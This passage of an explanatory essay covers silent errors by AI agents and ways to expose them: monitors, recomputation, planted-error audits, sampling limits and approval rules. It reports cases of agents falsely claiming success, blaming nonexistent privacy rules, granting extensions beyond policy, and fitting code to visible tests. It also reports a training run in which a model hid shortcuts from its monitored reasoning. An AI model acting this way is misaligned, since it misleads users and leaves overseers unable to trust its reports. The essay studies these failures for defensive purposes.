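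Singh then added a sentence about protecting privacy to the instructions. The agents blamed a nonexistent privacy or security rule for the missing data in 15 of 380 responses, up from 1 of 396. Such explanations were still rare, but they would hide a broken tool well, because a user who thinks the rule exists has no reason to report a fault.

### A monitor that checks answers in code

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabricated answers. Once an error message has appeared, a second and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. The monitor then checks the final answer in up to four ways:

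1. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that does not match.
2. For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tools' outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

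After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once, so a wrong veto does not have to ruin a correct answer.

| Outcome | No monitor | Without the fourth check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Using code matters because an earlier version, which used a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones in its 118 vetoes. The model had no correct answer to compare with, so its judgments were often guesses.

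The final version of the monitor still rejected some correct answers because its recalculation mishandled tasks that asked for a derived value, such as a total converted into another unit. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than a missing one. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls to each run, in which the agent itself took about 11 steps.

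The monitor helped least with partial data, where it reduced fabricated answers only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. Partial data causes no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating the $32,000 total from the same incomplete rows would have given the same figure. To catch the error, the monitor would have needed information from outside those rows, such as the full table's row count.

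The monitor therefore produced a selection effect of its own. There were fewer fabricated answers in total with the monitor, but the share that came from partial data, a fault that gives no warning, was about 46 percent, compared with about 34 percent without it.

### Does reasoning help?

The two experiments' results on reasoning seem to conflict. Kraishan compared three pairs of models, each from the same family, in which only one model reasons at length before acting. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often but were no more likely to recover.

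Kaynar and colleagues instead removed the written reasoning from their agents, leaving only actions. Fabricated answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent of all runs, and from 38 to 52 percent of runs with partial data. The share of correct answers barely changed, so the additional fabricated answers mainly replaced honest failures.

Both results could be right, because the experiments compared different things. Kraishan's non-reasoning models could still write text between tool calls and had instructions to work step by step. A little reasoning may help an agent notice that data looks incomplete, while longer private reasoning adds nothing.

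The measures also differed. A reasoning model might detect a wrong value and change course without mentioning it. Kraishan's judge would count this as a failure to notice, while a grader who looked only at the final answer would not. This would explain why the reasoning versions changed their actions more often. But if they had noticed more problems, they would probably have recovered more often too, and they did not.

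The evidence against reasoning is also weak. The largest difference, 16.6 points, came from the Qwen pair. The difference for DeepSeek was small enough to be chance, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

Whether an agent falsely reports success may depend more on what it reasons about than on how much it reasons. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that told users a task was complete when the records showed otherwise. Of eight model families, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate, making this false claim in 79 percent of its failures. In its written reasoning, it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

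Researchers could settle the question by running the same models with and without private reasoning, and recording both whether they notice a fault and whether the final answer is right. They would also need to test newer models, because neither experiment tested agents that use the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### How one accepted error spreads

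When an agent accepts an error early in a task, it uses that error in everything that follows. Suppose a query returns only 700 of 1,000 households because of a row limit, and the agent does not notice. It calculates the share of renters from those 700, draws a chart, writes a paragraph explaining why renting has declined, and saves a summary for next month's report. If the analyst checks the paragraph against the chart, or the chart against the table, everything agrees. Checking against the full database would expose the error, but the agent has no reason to query it again.

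In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how a single early error affected seven models using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Each model did each task twice, once normally and once with a wrong detail in its first tool call. For example, after a model had written a request for the weather in London, Gurram's program changed London to Manchester, and the tool returned the weather for Manchester.

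This one change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4 to 74.5 percent across 1,085 pairs of runs. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and no call returned an error message, the share rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. This larger increase is a less certain measure of the change's effect, because Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change.

In 286 pairs, the agent was right without the change and wrong with it. In 157 of them, it never repeated the call with the correct detail, even though most of these agents had written the correct detail themselves and the user's request was still available. They could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the city in the request with the city in the result.

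A panel of three AI judges also missed most of the spread. It estimated an increase in wrong answers of only 2.5 percentage points, compared with the 22.0 Gurram found by checking the tool calls and values directly. The judges compared answers with stored task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which did not include the correct temperatures. A simple text-matching score was even slightly better for the altered runs.

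Gurram's results look much worse than Kraishan's, where a wrong value barely changed how tasks ended. The main reason is probably that Kraishan compared only the final records, while Gurram also checked the values in the answer. The models Gurram tested were also older. Two of them showed almost no effect because they rarely made a valid tool call for the program to corrupt.

Even when an agent sees evidence against a false value, it may see it too late. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs with faults in simulated airline and retail services. In one type of fault, a tool reported that a flight change had succeeded although the reservation had not changed. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation, but in one example the agent told the customer about the change before it read the reservation.

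In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false value and also saw evidence against it. In 27 of these runs, the agent saw the evidence only after first using the disputed information, so looking things up in a different order might have prevented the error. In the other 17, the agent saw the evidence beforehand and relied on the false value anyway, so an earlier lookup alone would not have been enough.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to accept an error. If each step has an independent 2 percent chance of introducing a silent error that the agent accepts, a 20-step task has about a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one. Microsoft notes that errors like those in DELEGATE-52 may accumulate over repeated edits.

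### False reports of success

An agent can also turn a visible failure into a silent one by telling the user that the task is done. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveler who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the traveler finds out at check-in.

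ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such cases by inspecting the records an agent leaves behind. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to test agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and workplace support. A simulated user makes a request and answers the agent's questions. A program then checks whether the agent made all the required changes and no others.

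In one failed run, an employee with read-only access to a bank's internal system asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it, and the tool returned an error stating that the employee already had access to the application. The agent should have removed the old permission first. Instead, it told the employee "I've updated your access accordingly" and ended the conversation. Its reply hid from the employee a failure that the tool had reported to the agent.

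Another failure produced no error message. An insurance customer asked for more time to pay a bill. The agent looked up the account and found two extensions in the past year, the most the company allowed. It granted a third anyway and accurately told the customer what it had done. The customer would have no reason to complain, so the error could go unnoticed until somebody audited the account.

Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model. The table shows four of the models, including figures for GPT-5.4 from Microsoft.

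| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about equally often, but Claude Opus 5 was much more consistent. A user who carefully checks one result and finds it correct may still get a wrong result the next time they run the same task. If the agent reports success both times, the user has no way to know which result to check.

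Most failures involved an unsuccessful lookup, a tool error or an unmet requirement from which the agent did not recover. These made up 97.0 percent of failures for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4 percent for Claude Opus 5. So strong agents do not fix every problem that produces a signal, which limits the selection effect. In a business task, an agent may understand an error message and still not find a permitted way to finish. The failure is then silent to the user unless the agent admits it.

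The categories probably undercount wrong changes to records, because Li and colleagues gave each failure one label by applying rules in a fixed order, and used "wrong state update" only when no earlier rule applied. They also do not report how many failed runs ended with a false claim of success.

Advani counted false claims of success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which ended in failure. The agent claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 48 percent of failed retail tasks, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. A program identified the claims from phrases in the agent's last message, and a human reader agreed with it on 91.5 percent of a sample.

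The rate ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In separate tests with older models, agents managed personal apps and recorded whether they had succeeded. They had recorded success in 75.8 percent of the failed runs that Advani analyzed. That figure leaves out agents that never recorded an outcome and designs that always recorded success when they finished.

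None of the five AI judges that Advani tested could reliably distinguish false claims of success from true ones, even when some had the full task specification. They too tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

Some false reports come from the software around the model. In Gurram's experiment, some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message. The program accepted the final answer and ended the task before running the tool, so the user received an invented result. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with this program and 93.5 percent with an interface designed for tool calls. Users might blame the model for an error that a different program would largely prevent.

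False claims were much rarer in Advani's telecom tasks, at 3 percent of failures. In those tasks, the simulated customer could check the service independently. If an agent says it has restored a phone's data connection, the customer can look at the phone, but an airline customer cannot see the reservation database. The lower rate fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when users can check them, though Advani had only one such set of tasks, and it differed from the others in other ways.

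## Ways to make silent errors visible

The customers in Advani's telecom tasks could check their phones to see whether an agent's repair had worked. For most silent errors, somebody has to set up a check like this in advance, so that it happens even when no one suspects a problem.

The analyst's chart is an easy case. Suppose the agent typed the source line as ordinary text, so nothing connected it to the data. The analyst could ask for a script that works differently:

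1. As it loads each survey, the script labels every row with the survey's name.
2. When it calculates the 41 percent, it stores the label along with the figure.
3. It writes the source line from the stored label.
4. If somebody later edits the source line so that it no longer matches the label, the script stops with an error message and draws no chart.

A wrong credit would now stop the work, as the missing column did. But the script compares the source line only with a record of where the figure came from, so it would still draw a chart with 300 households missing.

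### Tests, assertions and totals

An assertion is a condition that the program checks on the real data every time it runs, whereas a test uses a chosen input. For example, an assertion might require that no percentage is above 100. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, describe a file of the companies in the S&P 500, a stock index, that puts all the companies for a date in one cell. An agent that took only the first company from each cell would produce a normal-looking table that followed one stock instead of the index. An assertion that every date has roughly 500 companies would stop the script at once. But somebody has to think of the condition, and a table with only 480 companies might still pass.

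*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to such signals. Thirty-six participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made automatic checks fail, and sometimes introduced one that passed them. Participants readily found the defects that failed the automatic checks. They often missed the ones that passed, while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence or misread the evidence they had. The experiment can't show whether passing the automatic checks made people less careful, since defects that pass may also be harder to see.

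Checking whether figures add up to a known total can reveal an error even when nobody knows what each figure should be. If every household either rents or owns, the two shares should add up to 100 percent. A script that wrongly includes households that skipped the question in the denominator gives 33 percent renters and about 47 percent owners. The missing 20 points reveal an error that would be hard to notice from the 33 percent alone. The total would not change if the script swapped the two groups, and it would not change much if the agent had received only 700 of 1,000 households. The most useful totals therefore come from outside the agent's work, such as the number of households that the survey's publisher reports.

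There is little direct evidence on reconciling totals. The closest is an experiment in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which an AI model reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each, some with a planted error. The model could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' official filings. It corrected 89 percent of errors in which another company's figure was repeated, so that the same number appeared twice in the brief. It corrected only 44 to 67 percent of other kinds of errors, such as transposed digits. The repeated number apparently helped the model decide which figures to check.

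### Links from claims to evidence

A link makes a comparison quicker, but a reader still has to make it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that attaches to each number the steps that produced it. One answer about an online shop gives 31.3 percent as the share of users who abandon their carts. A user who points at the number sees that 67.3 percent of South African mobile visitors put something in a cart, 36 percent went to the checkout, and the system subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3 percent is therefore a share of all those visitors, and the abandonment rate among people with something in their cart would be about 47 percent.

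Law and colleagues tested the links in two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated correct claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation, and wrong claims as less accurate with links than with program code or no explanation. Both shifts are in the right direction, but people who rate a claim as less accurate don't necessarily correct it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), links between claims and evidence lowered 26 researchers' trust in AI answers compared with ordinary citations, but the researchers edited the text about as much as before. Time pressure and a slow, complicated interface kept them from using the links properly.

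Readers who click a report's links can still be misled. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined AI agents that write research reports. More than 92 percent of their links worked, and a similar share led to relevant content, but factual accuracy fell as the agents made more tool calls. Seeing that a link leads to a page on the right topic is therefore a poor check of whether the report's claim is accurate.

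A passage that supports a claim may not be its source. Suppose the 41 percent came from one survey and the source line names another. If the analyst checks the named survey and finds 38 percent, the error comes to light, but if that survey also gives 41 percent, the check confirms a wrong credit. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests for this in AI systems that retrieve and cite documents, by replacing a value in the retrieved documents with a false one and asking the question again. If the answer keeps the old value, it probably came from the model's memory. The researchers found that models cite documents just as readily for answers from memory, and that checking whether the cited passage supports the claim detected this no better than chance. The analyst could run the same test by changing the answers in a copy of one survey and redrawing the chart.

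Links also don't show what an answer leaves out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47 percent of cases had invented content and 3.45 percent had omissions. A summary that only repeats statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by omitting a qualification.

### Recomputing from the original data

Recomputation catches a wider range of errors because it checks the result against a fresh calculation from the source. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, corrected 32 percent of planted errors when it could look up one line of the filings, 48 percent with three lines, and all of them with nine, enough to cover every figure.

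The reviewer's weakness was that it didn't always check the figures. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. In one part of the experiment, 30 percent did. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent unverified but still checked nothing.

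Skipping the checks was reasonable if the rate really was 3 percent, so the fault was in the reviewer's information rather than its arithmetic. The experiment tested only one AI model and provides little evidence about people. It suggests making recomputation a fixed step wherever silent errors would do serious harm, instead of leaving the decision to a reviewer who has heard that the agent is reliable.

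Recomputing a result can reveal an error only if it starts before the step that introduced the error. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built did little against missing rows because it started too late. Similarly, two analysts will agree on 33 percent if they both make the mistake of counting the households that skipped the question.

### Planted errors

Many of these checks depend on the reviewer paying attention. A manager can test this by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer reports. The share reported is an estimate of *f* in the cost formula, the share of silent errors that a check catches. It can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors and finds 7 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably had about 10 real errors, of which about 3 remain. This assumes that the real errors are as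 easy to find as the planted ones.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed the ratings, with instructions to verify rather than copy them. They caught 44 percent of 26 planted errors, although each was at least two points off on a five-point scale. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

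AI reviewers vary more widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, found 30. An earlier set of errors was so basic that general-purpose models quickly mastered it, so anyone who plants only obvious errors will overestimate their reviewers. For the harder set, Litvak also deleted text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

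Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader would ask whether they had reported only the results that suited them.

Anyone who plants errors in real work has to keep a list of them and remove them all before anybody uses the result. Otherwise, the test will add silent errors.

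### Stated uncertainty and refusal

An agent can expose a possible error by flagging the assumption behind it. Chen and Arifuzzaman gave Claude Haiku 4.5 data-preparation tasks with hidden problems, such as incomplete coverage or unconverted units. When the software around the model prompted it to consider such hazards, the share it mentioned rose from about 74 to 90 percent, and its average score rose by roughly a quarter. Most of the gain came from planning before the work and from fewer formatting failures when it submitted answers. Having the model criticize its work and try again contributed only about 6 percent. A program identified the warnings by keyword, so it may have counted some vague ones.

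This works only for problems that the agent can recognize and is willing to mention. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The agents that cheat most may therefore be the least likely to report problems with their work.

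When an agent refuses to answer, it leaves a visible gap instead of a possible silent error. If an undetected error costs $2,000 and the analyst can write the source line by hand for $15, the agent should refuse whenever the chance of an undetected error is above 0.75 percent (15/2,000), assuming the analyst makes no errors. An agent is unlikely to estimate such small probabilities well, so a rule based on something a program can check is more practical, such as refusing to write a source line when the stored label is missing.

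### Review by the same or a second model

An AI reviewer checks the work against its own expectations of correct work. This requires no written reference, but a reviewer with the same gaps as the author will accept the errors those gaps cause.

Models are particularly bad at correcting an answer they are still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that they often correct someone else's error but not the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, where zero would mean it corrected both equally often. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5 percent for 14 open models and reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. These models could evidently recognize many of the errors but did not check for them.

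A fresh conversation or a different model might help more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh conversations together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But on the 145 errors where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may have outperformed the two Opus reviews because GPT-5.4 was better at finding errors, rather than because it was a different model.

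The two models' blind spots also overlapped. Individually, the Opus and GPT-5.4 reviews found 56 and 64 errors. If their successes had been unrelated, together they should have found about 96:

56 + 64 − (56 × 64)/150 ≈ 96

They actually found 85, and both missed the other 65. Some errors are harder for everyone, so even models with nothing in common would miss some of the same ones. Song matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors automatically, so the exact counts are uncertain.

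*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Research that Song cites found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Even a different type of AI judge may not make independent errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of judges built specifically to make decisions.

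More reviewers still find more errors. In Litvak's test, running a model three times revealed nothing new, but combining all the general-purpose models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised it to 93. Omissions were still the hardest errors to find, as they were for Song's reviewers. GPT-5.4 found 58 percent of the planted factual errors but only 21 percent of the missing functions. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. A written list of what the work must contain would give the models something to check it against.

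### What a clean sample proves

Checking everything is often too expensive, so people audit a random sample. If the true error rate is *q*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit checks 60 source lines and finds no errors, the agent's error rate could still be 5 percent, because an agent that got one line in twenty wrong would have almost a 5 percent chance of passing. If the audit finds one error, the rate could be as high as about 8 percent by the same standard.

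In Lijo's experiment, another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate below about 2.1 percent. A reviewer was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5 percent, so it was not worth using here. However, the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they were not fully independent, and the real upper limit on the error rate is somewhat higher.

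The formula also holds only if the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only a share *f* of them, the limit becomes about 3/(*nf*). The right-hand column of the table uses *f* = 0.44, the share that Dong and colleagues measured.

| Clean random checks | Highest plausible error rate if the auditor notices every error | If the auditor notices 44 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 11% |
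| 140 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

If an auditor can't detect a certain kind of error, no number of clean checks shows that the error is absent. This happens, for example, when the auditor compares a figure with the same incomplete table it came from. It is therefore useful to plant known errors alongside a sampling audit, to test whether the auditor catches them.

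Sampling can miss rare but severe errors. If one item in 1,000 contains an error that costs $1 million, a sample of 60 has only a 6 percent chance of including one. Even 3,000 checks that found no errors would not rule out an average loss of $1,000 per item. For such errors, people need to check every item or keep the agent from taking the action that could cause them.

The sample must also be random, because auditing only the cases that an AI system flags reveals nothing about the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the US food assistance program. When the AI in the simulation flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, while 25 reached it by combining flagged-case review with ordinary review. After a model update, the count of clean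 checks should restart from zero.

### When a check backfires

People can learn to ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of wrong source lines and 5 percent of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 lines are wrong, it will raise 18 real alarms and 49 false ones. An analyst who finds that nearly three in four alarms are false may soon dismiss them all.

AI reviewers raise false alarms. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of usability problems in software, false reports made up 17 percent of Gemini's findings and 18 percent of ChatGPT's, compared with 0 to 14 percent for human inspectors. Song found that AI reviewers from another company sometimes flagged real tools as nonexistent, apparently because the models had not learned about those tools. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find Litvak's 71 errors, and Litvak did not assess how many of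 the other comments were right.

An agent can also tailor its work to the check. If it can read the shop's only test, which covers a single item, it can write code that passes and still charges the wrong price for a mixed cart. Hiding some tests from the agent makes this harder. Human reviewers whose bonus depends on finding planted errors may likewise learn to look for the kinds their manager tends to plant.

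Pressure on an agent can also hide errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but among the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The 61 percent measures words related to cheating, according to the passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behavior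 got worse.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

Reading an agent's reasoning is an incomplete check. *why do models task game* reports that models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive and typically just write "Let me summarize what I've done." The reasoning is still a partial signal, so it makes sense to protect it by penalizing a wrong result but not the admission of one. Organizations can treat their staff the same way. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an evaluation of AI-assisted social science, counts a researcher's decision to stop a flawed study as a success instead of a failed run.

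### Permissions, approvals and audits

How much freedom to give an agent depends on whether its errors are self-revealing and its actions reversible. It is best to decide this separately for each kind of action, since one agent may both reformat charts and send email.

| | People can undo the action | People cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors reveal themselves** | The agent acts alone. *Example: reformatting a chart* | A trial run on a copy, then a person's approval. *Example: emailing all staff* |
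| **Errors are silent** | The agent acts alone, with saved versions and regular audits. *Example: updating the household table* | An independent check of every item, then a person's approval. *Example: paying invoices* |

A trial run works for self-revealing errors because it lets them appear where they do no harm. If the agent first sends the staff email to a test address, the analyst will see that the salary list is attached. A trial payment with the wrong amount would still look normal, so the person approving it needs to see a comparison, such as the invoice next to the original order.

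Approval without such evidence adds little. Some people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they approved agents' commands without examining them. Asking for approval of every action probably makes this worse, so it is better to reserve approvals for actions that nobody can undo. Developers can also make more actions reversible. An agent can write drafts instead of sending messages, work on a copy of the database, or put payments in a queue for a day, though the queue helps only if somebody checks it.

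In reversible work, the interval between audits for silent errors has to be shorter than the time people have to undo the damage. In the earlier example, the cheapest interval for auditing the household table was 50 days. If the system deletes old versions after 30 days, the last correct copy could be gone before an audit finds the error, so the analyst should audit more often than every 30 days to leave time for repairs.

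Clean audits can justify giving an agent more freedom, but only for the kind of work that was audited. Reformatting 1,000 charts correctly, for example, doesn't show that an agent gets their source lines right. There must also be enough clean checks to support the required error rate, which is about 67 for Lijo's threshold of 4.5 percent.

Developers' guidance on agents tends to emphasize control. Google's public policy site describes its agents as "secure by design and with users in control" and calls its framework for secure agents "aspirational". Control lets a user stop an agent, but a silent error gives the user no reason to. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* comes closer to addressing this problem because it links the trust an agent needs to whether automatic checks exist. The aviation guideline MSG-3 is more specific than either, with separate questions about detection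 and safety. Developers could ask the same questions about each tool before they give an agent access to it, along with whether anyone could undo a wrong result.
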